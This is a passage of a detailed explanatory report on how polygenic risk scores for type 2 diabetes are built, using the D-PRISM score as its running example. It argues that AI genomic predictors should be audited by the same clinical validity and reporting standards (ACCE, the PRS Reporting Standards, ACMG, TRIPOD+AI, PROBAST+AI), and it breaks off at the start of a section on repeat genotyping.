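# Auditing AI genetic risk predictions by the standards set for type 2 diabetes polygenic scores

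## Polygenic scores for type 2 diabetes and the AI systems that read genomes

A polygenic risk score (PRS) estimates a person's susceptibility to a disease as a weighted sum of the genetic risk variants they carry. Researchers have been building these scores for type 2 diabetes for more than a decade, and AI systems now offer the same kind of estimate. In this report, an AI genomic predictor is any learned system, other than a fixed weighted sum, that estimates disease risk from genetic data, alone or with other data. The record of the diabetes scores is a practical guide to testing these newer systems, but readers need to know how the scores work to understand it.

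### The disease and the case for finding risk early

In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, so blood sugar rises. The PGS Catalog, an open database of published polygenic scores, describes it as a chronic disease that can develop gradually over a lifetime and is linked to both environment and heredity. Huerta-Chagoya, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-ancestry polygenic risk scores for the prediction of type 2 diabetes*, put the number of people living with it at about 589 million, with 853 million projected for 2050. Over time it can damage the eyes, kidneys and heart. It disproportionately affects people of South Asian, African American and Hispanic or Latin American ancestry.

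Doctors currently screen people who already have risk factors: overweight or obesity, an age above 35, or a family history of diabetes. Ge, Irvin and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a trans-ancestry polygenic risk score*, point out that illness and death from the disease have not fallen despite years of prevention work, and suggest that most interventions probably come too late. The main argument for a genetic score is that a laboratory could compute it decades before a person's weight or glucose indicates risk, because inherited DNA barely changes after conception. This does not establish that the score would improve anyone's health.

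### Variants, association studies and linkage disequilibrium

A variant is a place in the genome where people's DNA differs. Most variants in a polygenic risk score (PRS) are single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), where one DNA letter replaces another. The alternative forms of a variant are called alleles, and the one associated with more disease is the risk allele. Since people inherit one copy of each chromosome from each parent, a person carries zero, one or two risk alleles at almost every variant.

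A genome-wide association study (GWAS) identifies alleles associated with the disease. Researchers collect genotypes from many people with diabetes (cases) and without it (controls), then test each variant separately for association. They normally adjust for age, sex and "principal components", numerical summaries of how genetically similar the participants are. The resulting table of summary statistics lists an effect size and a margin of error for each variant. The effect size is usually the natural logarithm of an odds ratio. For example, 0.10 means that each extra copy of the allele multiplies the odds of disease by about 1.11. Research groups can share the table freely because it contains no individual genomes.

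With so many tests, chance alone produces many apparent hits, so geneticists call an association significant only when its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸. For type 2 diabetes, 1,289 distinct signals meet this threshold. Many variants that miss it still carry a little information, and most modern polygenic scores include them.

A variant can be associated with a disease without affecting it. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so a harmless variant can show a strong association because it sits near a harmful one. This correlation between nearby variants is called linkage disequilibrium (LD). It differs between populations because their histories have reshuffled the DNA in different ways. A variant that reliably marks a harmful neighbour in Europeans may mark it poorly in West Africans.

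Researchers therefore sort participants into genetic ancestry groups before they run the analysis. Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues used five groups: African or African American, Admixed American, East Asian, European and South Asian. They assigned people by genetic similarity to reference samples, such as those of the 1000 Genomes Project, a public catalogue of human variation. For cohorts with a single ancestry, they used the country of recruitment. The groups are a convenience, since ancestry is continuous, and the researchers acknowledge that discrete categories fit people of mixed ancestry badly.

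### The weighted sum

The formula itself is short:

PRS = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Here xⱼ is the number of risk alleles (0, 1 or 2) that the person carries at variant j, and βⱼ is that variant's weight. An invented score with three variants shows the arithmetic.

| Variant | Weight | Person A: copies | A: contribution | Person B: copies | B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.00 |
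| 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Sum | | 3 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.20 |

Both people carry three risk alleles, but A's have larger weights. The 0.30 difference in log-odds means A's odds of diabetes are about 1.35 times B's, if the weights are right and all else is equal. Real scores usually have far more terms, most with far smaller weights. Scores in the PGS Catalog range from a handful of variants to more than ten million.

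A raw sum of 0.50 means little without other people's scores for comparison, so researchers subtract a population's average and divide by its standard deviation (SD). The result depends on which population they use. Suppose the three risk alleles have frequencies of 30%, 50% and 40% in one population. The average score there is 0.32 and the SD is 0.21, so A is about 0.9 SD above average. In a second population, with frequencies of 50%, 60% and 40%, the average is 0.46 and the same person is only about 0.2 SD above it. To address this, Ge and colleagues adjusted their 2022 diabetes score for ancestry after computing the sum, so that clinics could apply one cutoff to everybody.

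Absolute risk is the probability of developing the disease within a stated period. Calculating it from a raw or standardised score also requires knowing how common the disease is among people of the same age and background. A score associated with doubled odds raises a baseline risk of 5% to about 9.5%, and a baseline risk of 20% to about 33%.

### Where the weights come from

*A harmonized benchmarking framework for implementation-aware evaluation* (2026), which compares 46 PRS tools, points out that the formula is simple but the effects are hard to estimate. Copying the weights straight from the GWAS table produces a poor score, partly because of linkage disequilibrium and partly because of noise.

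LD leads to double counting. Suppose two neighbouring variants have a correlation of 0.8 and only the first affects diabetes, with an effect of 0.10, assuming a common scale and no noise. The GWAS tests them separately, so it yields 0.10 for the first and 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 for the second. A score that uses both weights counts one effect nearly twice. An analyst who knows the correlation can recover the true effects, 0.10 and 0, by solving two equations. But if the analyst uses a correlation of 0.4 from the wrong population, the same equations give roughly 0.08 and 0.05. The second variant, which has no effect, then gets a weight half the size of the true effect, and the score will mispredict risk in any population where the two variants are less correlated.

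The traditional remedy is to keep one variant from each correlated cluster and drop those whose p-value is too high. This avoids the double counting but throws information away. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic prediction via Bayesian regression and continuous shrinkage priors*, proposed the method that the recent diabetes scores use, PRS-CS. It keeps all the variants and shrinks their weights. Before seeing the data, the method assumes that each true effect comes from a bell curve centred on zero:

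βⱼ ~ N(0, φψⱼ)

The global setting φ applies to all variants and reflects how sparse the genetic effects are overall. The local setting ψⱼ is specific to variant j, and the method learns it from the data. For a variant without correlated neighbours, the method keeps a fraction φψⱼ / (φψⱼ + s²) of the GWAS estimate, where φψⱼ is the prior variance and s is the standard error of the estimate. This shrinks noise almost to zero but changes well-supported effects little. If s is 0.02, for example, an estimate of 0.02 with a prior variance of 0.00004 keeps 9% of its size and shrinks to about 0.002, while an estimate of 0.15 with a prior variance of 0.0036 keeps 90% and shrinks to 0.135.

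To account for correlations between variants, PRS-CS divides the genome into blocks and updates all the effects in a block together. It takes the correlations from an LD reference panel, a sample of genomes from a matching population, and needs only that panel and the GWAS table. The analyst tries a few fixed values of φ and keeps the one that predicts best in a separate set of people; another version of the method learns φ automatically. When Ge and colleagues tried PRS-CS on type 2 diabetes in a Boston hospital biobank, it did about as well as LDpred, an earlier Bayesian method, and both did much better than the traditional remedy.

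PRS-CS works with one GWAS at a time. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Polygenic Prediction in Ancestrally Diverse Populations*, extended it to several, under the name PRS-CSx. *Assessing polygenic risk score models for applications in populations*, a comparison of methods with Vietnam as its example, gives the assumption as follows, for variant j in population k:

βⱼₖ ~ N(0, (σₖ² / Nₖ) φψⱼ)

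Nₖ is the size of that population's GWAS, and σₖ² is the variation that genes don't explain. ψⱼ has no subscript k because all the populations share a single local setting for each variant. Strong evidence for a variant in a large European study therefore reduces the shrinkage of that variant's effect in a small African one. The effects can still differ between populations, and each population keeps its own LD panel and allele frequencies. In simulations by Ruan and colleagues, sharing the setting raised the variance explained by 10.6% in East Asian samples and 16.4% in African samples, compared with running PRS-CS separately on each GWAS and combining the results.

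PRS-CSx produces one score per GWAS, and these scores must then be combined. For the 2022 diabetes score, Ge and colleagues merged the effects from European, African American and Japanese studies inside the algorithm, which produced a single list of 1,259,754 weights that needed no tuning. The most recent large score used a different method.

### How the D-PRISM score was built

D-PRISM (Diabetes Polygenic Risk Scores in Multiple ancestries) is an international consortium. Its score, which Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues published in April 2026, is the running example from here on. The researchers pooled 125 GWAS datasets with 359,819 cases and 1,825,729 controls. They kept some cohorts out of that pool for later use, even though a GWAS with 16% more people was available.

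| Ancestry group | GWAS datasets | People in GWAS | People in tuning cohort | People in validation cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African or African American | 23 | 128,695 | 6,779 | 18,695 |
| Admixed American | 16 | 82,013 | 5,747 | 15,503 |
| East Asian | 36 | 400,683 | 2,837 | 32,202 |
| European | 34 | 1,486,934 | 21,706 | 94,261 |
| South Asian | 16 | 87,223 | 5,715 | 4,311 |

Europeans make up 68% of the people in the GWAS pool and South Asians 4%. The method can use data from one group to improve estimates for another, but the researchers acknowledge that the largest European cohorts still strongly influence the effect sizes.

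The consortium also rebuilt the LD panels. The standard ones use an older list of variants that represents non-European genomes poorly, and samples of only a few hundred people per group. The consortium compiled a wider list, chosen to cover several ancestries, and computed correlations in much larger samples of its own. Combining the two variant lists with the two sources of correlations gave four panels per group. In every group, the best scores used the wider list, the larger samples, or both. In 2019, Ge and colleagues had found that a bigger panel made only a marginal difference, but they tested this with European reference data, where the standard panels work best.

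The team then tuned the models, a step the paper calls training. They built 360 candidate models by combining the four panels with five values of φ and different choices of GWAS: the ancestry group's own, the European or East Asian one, or all five jointly. They selected 18 of these by incremental AUC, using one cohort per ancestry group that did not overlap with the GWAS. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-case, and incremental AUC is how much it rises when the genetic score is added to a model that already includes age, sex and the principal components.

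For the multi-ancestry version, the tuning cohort also settled how much each of the five component scores should count:

score = b₁·PRS(African) + b₂·PRS(Admixed American) + b₃·PRS(East Asian) + b₄·PRS(European) + b₅·PRS(South Asian)

After standardising each component, the researchers estimated the five b's in the tuning cohort and fixed them before computing scores in the validation cohorts. There were at least four validation cohorts per ancestry group, with 164,972 people in all, none of whom had contributed to the weights or the choice of model. The scores predict diabetes in all five groups, though less well in people of African ancestry.

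The b's differ between target groups, so D-PRISM is really five scores with five components each. This is why the catalogue entry for the preprint, Huerta-Chagoya, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Multi-ancestry polygenic risk scores for the prediction of type 2 diabetes*, lists 25 files of weights, each with between 0.93 and 2.33 million variants. Anyone can download the files, but to use them as intended, one must first decide which ancestry group a person belongs to, and it isn't obvious which group to choose for someone with, say, one Nigerian and one Korean grandparent.

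### Four kinds of AI genomic predictor

Journalists and companies use the phrase "AI that reads your genome" for systems with very different inputs and outputs. The output matters most for an audit, because auditors can test disease risk predictions only if the system makes them.

| Kind of system | Input | Output | Disease probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on individual genotypes | A person's alleles at many variants | A number for each disease | Usually yes |
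| Model that combines a PRS with health records | A finished PRS, plus age, diagnoses, measurements | Chance of a diagnosis, often within a set time | Yes |
| DNA sequence model that scores single variants | A stretch of DNA or protein, with and without a change | Predicted molecular effect or damage | No |
| Language model that computes or explains a risk | A genotype file or test report, and a question | A percentile, a category or a piece of text | Only if a further calculation supplies one |

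Neural networks trained on individual genotypes are the AI systems most similar to the PRS. In a weighted sum, a risk allele adds the same amount regardless of the person's other variants. A network can also learn that an allele matters only when another is present. Learning this requires participants' individual genotypes, because GWAS summary tables list variants one by one. In *PRSformer*, Dibaeinia, German and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on about 5 million people and 140,000 variants. Its early layers combine each variant with its close neighbours, roughly within the range of LD, and later layers cover wider regions. It predicts 18 autoimmune and inflammatory conditions, but not type 2 diabetes. The data come from a private cohort, so the work is harder for outsiders to repeat than D-PRISM.

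A network of this type typically outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each disease. This number can be read as a probability, but it reflects how common the disease was in the training cohort, which may not resemble the people who later use the system. And unless the developers built time into the training, it is the probability of having the disease rather than of getting it in the next ten years.

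Models that combine a PRS with health records take in genetic information only through the PRS, which enters as one number alongside age, body mass index, blood tests and past diagnoses. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which concerns an explainable tool for predicting type 2 diabetes from polygenic scores, gives the usual rationale that genetic and clinical data capture complementary sources of risk. More ambitious models treat a medical history as a sequence of events and learn to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. Because records are dated, these models can estimate absolute risk over a stated period, which is what doctors and patients generally want. They also inherit every weakness of the PRS they use, and a transformer does not correct a score that ranks people of African ancestry poorly.

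DNA sequence models, which get most of the publicity, predict the effects of individual variants rather than a person's risk of disease. Brandes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Genetics*, reviews the main ones. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, takes a DNA sequence and predicts thousands of measurements of what the cell does with it, such as how active a gene is. Running it with and without a variant gives the variant's predicted effect. Evo 2 learned from the genomes of many species which sequences are likely to occur in nature, and a variant that makes a sequence much less likely is probably harmful. AlphaMissense rates changes of a single building block in a protein as damaging or benign. This rating does not depend on the person's age or the million other variants they carry, so it is not the person's risk, though it may look like a probability. Strictly, these models become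 AI genomic predictors only when a further step turns their output into a person's risk. That step is not trivial for diabetes because, as Brandes notes, existing variant scores are mostly optimised for single-gene diseases, and some studies suggest that they work poorly for diseases with many small genetic causes.

Some developers have taken that step, so the categories overlap. *A Systematic Review on the Generative AI Applications in Human Medical Genomics* (2025) describes two systems, Epi-PRS and epiBrainLLM, that use large sequence models to predict chemical activity along the genome from a person's own DNA, then use those predictions to estimate disease risk. This work covers diabetes, among other diseases. Phenformer, the subject of *Multi-megabase scale genome interpretation with genetic language models* (2025), predicts the risk of type 2 diabetes and other diseases from DNA sequence,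 and its developers combined its predictions with those of ordinary PRS methods. An auditor should classify such systems by their final output, whatever their architecture.

Language models that compute or explain a risk for a user may contain no genetic model. For example, an AI agent can load an add-on called *gwas prs*, which searches the PGS Catalog for a suitable score, reads the raw file that a customer can download from 23andMe or AncestryDNA, matches the variants and computes the same weighted sum as in the three-variant example. It then compares the sum with the mean and SD of a reference population and returns a percentile and a label of low, average, elevated or high. The language model chooses the score and explains the result, and it can get either wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

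People can easily mistake a percentile for a probability. If a person at the 90th percentile has double the average odds and the baseline risk is 5%, that person's risk is about 9.5%. A chatbot can also state a percentage when a user pastes in a test report, whether or not it has calculated one. Before testing that number, an auditor has to establish which score, reference population and baseline risk produced it, if any did.

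## What clinical validity means and why it applies to AI predictions

A genetic test has clinical validity if its result predicts the disease in the people it is intended for. Clinical validity is one part of ACCE (analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications), the framework that evaluators most often apply to genetic tests. Evaluators have mostly used ACCE for single-gene disorders, but *Evaluation of polygenic score applications* (Moorthie, Janus and colleagues, 2023) explains how to extend it to polygenic scores, and most of its reasoning also applies to AI predictions.

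### The four parts of ACCE

Analytical validity means that the test measures accurately and reliably. For a diabetes score, the laboratory must read the person's alleles and compute the score correctly, and get the same result from a second sample. Clinical validity concerns whether high scorers develop diabetes more often than low scorers, and about as often as the test predicts. Clinical utility is the likelihood that using the test improves people's health. The ethical, legal and social part covers access to testing and treatment, insurance, discrimination, consent and ownership of data.

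A test can have any of these properties without the next. Suppose a laboratory sells a diabetes score based on 50 variants. The laboratory reads all 50 correctly, and repeat samples give identical scores. But the variants come from a small early study, and most of its associations were chance findings. Customers with high scores develop diabetes no more often than customers with low ones, so the score has analytical validity but no clinical validity.

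The laboratory then switches to well-supported weights, and high scorers do develop diabetes more often, so the score now has clinical validity. One clinic offers it to 60-year-olds who already have a blood glucose test every year, and gives them the same advice on diet whatever the result. The score lacks utility in this clinic because it changes nobody's care. Another clinic uses it to start glucose tests earlier in life, and a trial there finds fewer complications, so the score has utility in that clinic. Ethical problems may remain, for example if the score predicts poorly for patients of African ancestry, or if insurers can obtain the results.

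The dependence is stronger in the other direction, because laboratory errors weaken predictions, and a test that cannot predict diabetes is unlikely to help anyone avoid it.

Researchers establish clinical validity by comparing predictions with what happens to people, but establishing clinical utility takes more evidence. In *Laboratory perspectives in the development of polygenic risk scores for disease*, Reddi, Wand and colleagues (2023) warn against assuming utility from good predictions and call for trials in which doctors act on the score. When they wrote, no large study had established the utility of any polygenic score. In *Polygenic risk scores*, Nöthen and Schumacher (July 2026) still found that clinical use lagged well behind the statistical methods.

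A less demanding approach, which Moorthie and colleagues describe as linked evidence, is to combine data on a test's accuracy with what decision makers already know about treating the disease. How safe this is depends on the treatment. Abu-El-Haija, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The clinical application of polygenic risk scores*, think it may be prudent to borrow from established practice when the response to a high score is a fasting glucose check, and imprudent when it is preventive surgery for cancer. Diabetes is therefore one of the easier cases, since a false alarm often leads to little more than a blood test.

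Moorthie and colleagues also distinguish scientific validity, the evidence that what is measured is related to the disease at all. For a single-gene disorder, this is evidence that a particular variant causes illness. For a polygenic score, it is evidence that the score as a whole is related to the disease, because many of the variants are only located near the ones that cause harm. Evaluators must therefore look at how researchers built the score and which data they used. The same applies to a neural network, whose individual inputs can't be assumed to cause the disease.

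### A test, a population and a purpose

Clinical validity belongs to a particular use of a score, not to its weights. Moorthie and colleagues distinguish an assay, which is a method of measurement, from a test, which is the use of that assay for a given disease, population and purpose. Under this definition, one diabetes score can give rise to several tests: a screen for healthy 30-year-olds, a ten-year forecast for women who had diabetes in pregnancy, and a way of telling type 2 diabetes from other forms in a patient who is already ill. Evidence for one test is not evidence for the others. Reddi and colleagues specifically rule out using polygenic scores for diagnosis, because researchers have neither designed nor tested them for patients with symptoms.

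Population matters partly because of arithmetic. Suppose a cutoff on the score flags 60% of the people who will develop diabetes within ten years (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The figures below are invented, and each row covers 1,000 people.

| Setting | Will develop diabetes | Flagged | Flagged people who develop it | Unflagged people who develop it |
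|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic for people with raised blood sugar | 300 | 320 | 180 (56%) | 120 of 680 (18%) |
| Young adults in general practice | 50 | 220 | 30 (14%) | 20 of 780 (3%) |

The score, cutoff, sensitivity and specificity are the same in both rows. Yet a person flagged in the clinic is more likely than not to develop diabetes, while a person flagged in general practice probably won't. The figure patients care about is the positive predictive value, the percentage of flagged people who develop the disease. A company that measured it in the clinic and advertised it to young adults would overstate their risk fourfold.

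Real differences between settings are usually worse than this, because sensitivity and specificity can change too. Hospital patients tend to have more severe disease, which is easier to identify, so a test evaluated in a hospital can seem more accurate than it will be in general practice. The mix of ages and ancestries also differs between settings.

A test's purpose determines the period over which its accuracy should be measured. Moorthie and colleagues give the example of a prostate cancer test for men aged 40. It may look very accurate over 50 years of follow-up, but that accuracy is meaningless if doctors want to know who will develop cancer in the next ten. The purpose also determines how the disease should be defined. Reddi and colleagues contrast a score for type 2 diabetes defined by HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar over recent months, with one whose definition also includes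 end-stage kidney disease. These scores predict different things even if both are labelled "type 2 diabetes". A laboratory that wanted to use an obesity score to predict diabetes would first have to validate it for diabetes, even though the conditions are related.

The acceptable error also depends on purpose, so there is no general threshold for clinical validity. A person deciding whether to exercise more can tolerate a rougher estimate than one deciding on an invasive procedure. Roberts, Flaum and Evans point out in *Clinical implementation of polygenic risk scores* (2025) that risk is a continuum, so a clinic has to choose where to put the line between "average" and "high". An auditor should choose that line before seeing the results.

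### Reporting standards for polygenic scores

An evaluator cannot judge any of this if a study leaves out who took part or how the researchers defined diabetes. In *Improving reporting standards for polygenic scores in risk prediction studies*, Wand, Lambert and colleagues (2021) drew up the Polygenic Risk Score Reporting Standards to address such omissions. The PGS Catalog collaborated on the work with the Clinical Genome Resource, a programme that assesses the medical relevance of genes and variants. The standards have 22 items grouped under six themes.

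| Theme | Items | What researchers should report |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Study type; purpose and predicted outcome | Whether they are building a score or testing one, what it predicts, and for what use |
| Population and data | Study design and recruitment; demographics; ancestry; genetic data; non-genetic variables; outcome; missing data | Who took part, how they determined ancestry, how they read the DNA, and how they defined the disease |
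| Development | Score construction; type of risk model; fitting of combined models | How they chose and weighted variants, whether the risk is relative or absolute, and over what period |
| Evaluation | Score distribution; predictive ability; discrimination; calibration; subgroup analyses | How well the score performs, with and without other variables, and in which groups |
| Limits and clinical implications | Interpretation; limitations; generalisability; intended uses | What the score adds to existing risk models, and for whom it may not work |
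| Transparency | Availability of the score | Everything an outsider needs to compute it, including variants and weights |

While drafting the standards, Wand and colleagues surveyed 30 publications on polygenic scores. Many gave too little detail, or none, about participants' ancestry, the score's predictive ability, or how to reproduce the score. Without knowing the participants' ancestry, readers cannot tell which population the evidence covers.

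The standards govern reporting and don't set a minimum accuracy. A research team could satisfy all 22 items with a score whose AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, if it reported that result fully. Wand and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed best practices for building scores, and they leave clinical utility out of scope. *Polygenic risk scores in clinical applications* (Schumacher, Nöthen and Heilmann-Heimbach, 2026) still lists insufficient standardisation of methods among the open problems. A score must therefore meet the standards before it can be judged, but "meets the reporting standards" on a company's website is not a claim about accuracy.

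Most of the items apply unchanged to an AI genomic predictor, since a neural network also has training participants, an outcome definition and a calibration. The items on score construction and availability are exceptions because they are written for a list of variants with one weight each. Wand and colleagues anticipated deep neural networks "of lesser clarity", asked researchers to describe such models well enough for others to run them, and called for supplementary frameworks.

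### The ACMG points to consider

The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) issued two statements on polygenic scores in 2023, one for clinicians and one for laboratories. Following them is voluntary. The statements address practice more directly than the reporting standards do, and they consist mostly of warnings.

Abu-El-Haija and colleagues set out eight points for clinicians. A polygenic score gives a statistical prediction, not a diagnosis, and a low score does not rule out significant risk. The prediction may be poor if the patient differs from the population used to derive the score. A polygenic score alone is the wrong test when doctors suspect a single-gene cause, which matters for diabetes because some rare forms have one. Doctor and patient should agree beforehand on how they will use the result, care should be based on evidence (of which there was little), and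 follow-up should match professional guidelines where they exist. Finally, they advise against using the scores to select embryos.

The laboratory statement, by Reddi and colleagues, covers what a provider must establish before selling a score. They note that no polygenic score had yet proved equally accurate and informative across ancestries. They recommend that laboratories convert relative risks into absolute ones where suitable population figures exist, since most people understand those better, and that reports include the period of the prediction and the groups in which the score performs less well. A laboratory that adopts an improved algorithm must validate it again. They wrote that last recommendation with occasional updates in mind, and it becomes far more demanding for AI products, which developers may update every few weeks.

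### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Two newer tools, designed with AI in mind, cover prediction models throughout medicine. One is *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting checklist of 27 items, or 52 with sub-items, for any study that develops or evaluates a prediction model, whether the model is a regression or a neural network. Researchers should describe the intended users, the differences between the training and evaluation data, and performance in key subgroups with margins of error. They should also say how an outsider can obtain predictions, whether through a formula, code or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software submit inputs and receive outputs.

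Collins and colleagues state that the checklist is not for appraising quality. They also prefer "evaluation" to "validation" because, they write, there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model". This fits the account above, since the evidence for a model can only come from particular people in particular places.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is the companion tool for judging quality. It has 34 questions about participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. Sixteen cover how well the developers built the model, and the other 18 cover the risk of bias in its evaluation, meaning the risk that the published accuracy differs systematically from the true accuracy. Assessors answer each question on a scale from yes to no, or record that there is no information, and then rate each of the four areas as low, high or unclear concern. A single bad answer does not automatically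 make an area high concern.

Some of the questions help detect errors that are easy to make with AI. One is whether the predictors would be available at the time of use. A model trained on health records might learn that people who take metformin, a diabetes drug, have diabetes, but this is useless for prediction because doctors usually prescribe metformin after the diagnosis. Another question concerns leakage, where information about the people in the test set reaches the model during training. A third concerns class imbalance. If only 5% of participants have diabetes, developers may train the model on an artificial sample in which half do, so that it has enough cases to learn from. Unless they correct for this afterwards, a person whose true risk is 5% may receive a prediction of about 50%.

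Reviewers have begun to use the new version of PROBAST on diabetes predictions. The 2026 review *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* covers women who had diabetes in pregnancy, and its two assessors judged regression and AI models with the same 34 questions. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, also from 2026, used the older version, partly because so many studies did not report leakage safeguards, tuning and calibration that the new one would mostly have recorded missing information. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a system for scoring how complete such reports are.

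| Document | Covers | What it governs | Sets a minimum accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygenic Risk Score Reporting Standards (2021) | Polygenic scores | Reporting | No |
| ACMG statements (2023) | Polygenic scores in clinics and laboratories | Use and provision | No |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Any clinical prediction model | Reporting | No |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Any clinical prediction model | Quality of development, bias in evaluation | No |

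### The argument for holding AI to the same criteria

TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI apply to AI by design. ACCE and the polygenic score standards do not mention most of the systems now on offer, so a developer could reply that they were made for something else. The case against that reply has three premises:

1. An AI genomic predictor makes the same claim as a polygenic score, namely that a person with this genome has this risk of disease.
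2. Testing the claim requires only predictions and later outcomes, so evaluators can test a model that nobody is able to interpret.
3. The known failures of polygenic scores come largely from the data, and AI systems learn from the same kinds of data.

If these hold, an AI prediction needs the same evidence as a polygenic score before anyone relies on it. Whether the law requires the developer to produce that evidence is a separate question.

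Clinical validity is defined by what a test predicts, regardless of how it arrives at the prediction, so the definition covers both weighted sums and neural networks. Moons and colleagues go further and call any strict division between statistical and AI methods a "false dichotomy". Such a line seems hard to draw, since a logistic regression with interaction terms and a very small neural network can be nearly the same model.

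Clinical validity is hard to apply to some of the most prominent genomic AI systems because they rank variants, not people. It would be unreasonable to fault AlphaMissense, a protein model, for failing to predict who gets diabetes. Variant ratings have their own standards. Under 2015 guidelines from the ACMG and the Association for Molecular Pathology, laboratories weigh several kinds of evidence to place a variant in one of five categories. Moorthie and colleagues note that such guidelines may not suit common diseases.

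This objection is correct, and it limits the argument's scope. The criteria apply once someone turns the output into a statement about a person's risk. If a company uses a sequence model to choose weights for a million variants and adds them up, the result is a polygenic score and needs its own evidence. The criteria also apply to vague statements about risk. If a chatbot tells some users that their risk is "elevated", an evaluator can check whether they develop diabetes more often than users whose risk it described as average. If a developer denies that the output indicates anything about risk, nobody should use it to estimate risk.

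**Predictions and outcomes.** An evaluation can start from a very small table. Here are five invented people whom researchers followed for ten years.

| Person | Predicted ten-year risk | Developed diabetes? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | Yes |
| B | 20% | No |
| C | 12% | Yes |
| D | 8% | No |
| E | 5% | No |

There are six ways to pair someone who developed diabetes with someone who did not. The person who developed diabetes had the higher prediction in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The average prediction was 15%, but 40% of the group developed the disease, so the predictions were too low on average. Five people are too few to validate a predictor, but the procedure is the same for 50,000 people, whether the predictions come from a weighted sum, a transformer or a doctor's judgment. With an added column for ancestry group, the evaluator can repeat the calculation within each group.

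PROBAST+AI reflects this independence. Assessors who study an existing model in new people complete only the tool's evaluation half, and Moons and colleagues point out that a poorly built model can have a sound evaluation. A company can therefore keep its model secret and still let outsiders test it through an API. Polygenic scores are also less transparent than they can seem. Anyone can read the million weights in a D-PRISM file, but few of those weights explain why a person gets diabetes.

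A critic could still argue that opaque models fail in ways such tests miss. Suppose a hospital genotyped most of its diabetes patients on one type of array and most of its healthy volunteers on another. A flexible model could learn to recognise the array. It would do very well on other people from the same hospital and fail everywhere else. An analyst can check a published list of weights for variants known to read differently on the two arrays, but a network provides no such list. Moorthie and colleagues observe that machine learning algorithms are often opaque and fit traditional regulation badly, especially when they keep changing.

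Testing in several places that differ in equipment, recruitment and population helps, since a shortcut that works in one hospital will probably fail in another. It also helps to tie the evidence to a fixed version of the model and repeat the evaluation after each update. Some of the difficulty also arises without AI. Moorthie and colleagues report that polygenic scores with equal accuracy across a population can place the same person in different risk categories, such as high risk on one score and average risk on another.

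These replies do not fully answer the objection. Outcome tests measure average performance among the kinds of people in the sample, and they reveal little about errors on rare inputs. An evaluator also cannot tell from the outputs alone whether the people tested were absent from the training data. Confirming this requires either the developer's records or participants whose data the developer could never have had. So the premise holds for measuring accuracy, but a developer should supply more evidence, and more kinds of it, when a model is opaque.

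A model learns the definition of disease used in its training data. If the data come from billing codes, some people who had a test to rule out diabetes will appear as cases. If they come from UK Biobank, whose participants are volunteers, they do not represent the general population of the United Kingdom. If four fifths of the participants have European ancestry, the model has few examples of the variants and LD patterns that are common in other populations. These problems arise whether the software fits a weighted sum or a transformer. Some failures have other causes. Moons and colleagues describe reviews in which most studies of AI prediction models were at high risk of bias, because of problems that included small samples, poor handling of missing values, overfitting and inadequate measurement of performance.

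AI enthusiasts reasonably argue that flexible models might learn what linear ones cannot. They might capture interactions between alleles, and a model that uses the surrounding DNA sequence might also identify which of several correlated variants causes harm. A score based on the harmful variant itself would depend less on LD and might remain more accurate across populations. If so, the history of the diabetes scores would be a poor guide to how well AI predictions will perform.

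Greater flexibility may help some AI systems predict accurately in people of different ancestries, but this has to be confirmed by measuring their accuracy in each group, as the criteria already require. No model architecture can recover a diagnosis that nobody recorded, and the flexibility that helps a model find real interactions also makes it more able to fit noise and quirks of a particular hospital's data.

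The argument does not depend on this premise, because the first two premises are enough to show that the criteria apply and that evaluators can use them. The claim about shared data helps auditors decide what to check first, namely the ancestry of the training participants, the definition of the disease and how people entered the study. If AI systems also have failures of their own, auditors will need further tests.

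## Whether the same genome gets the same answer

A person's inherited DNA barely changes, so a risk estimate based on it should be stable, but it can vary in two ways. One system may give a different result when someone repeats the test, because the laboratory missed some variants or the software uses randomness. Or two systems that predict diabetes equally well across a population may put the same person in different risk categories. A polygenic score generally gives similar results when the test is repeated, but different scores often disagree about the same person.

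### From a DNA sample to a score

Most laboratories read DNA with a genotyping array, a chip that measures roughly half a million chosen variants, but a modern score may need seven million. Software infers the rest by imputation. It compares the measured variants with a reference panel of thousands of sequenced genomes, finds matching stretches of chromosome, and fills in the variants between the measured ones. Imputation relies on LD and is accurate for common variants, less accurate for rare ones, and impossible for variants that the panel lacks.

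Once the weights are fixed, the raw score can change only if a genotype is wrong or missing. In the invented three-variant score, person A had a sum of 0.50, about 0.9 SD above the first population's average. If the laboratory fails to read variant 1 and the software counts it as zero copies, the sum drops to 0.20, about 0.6 SD below average. If the software instead fills in the population's average number of copies, the sum is 0.38, about 0.3 SD above average. An auditor therefore needs to know how a system handles missing genotypes.

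Scores based on only a few variants are especially vulnerable to changes in which variants are tested. *Genotype-derived interpretive categories of drug response in 908 pharmacogenomic reports* examined reports issued to Chinese patients with type 2 diabetes, including a diabetes score based on four variants. The variants on the test panel changed over time, and only 476 reports covered all four.

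### Genotyping the same people again and again

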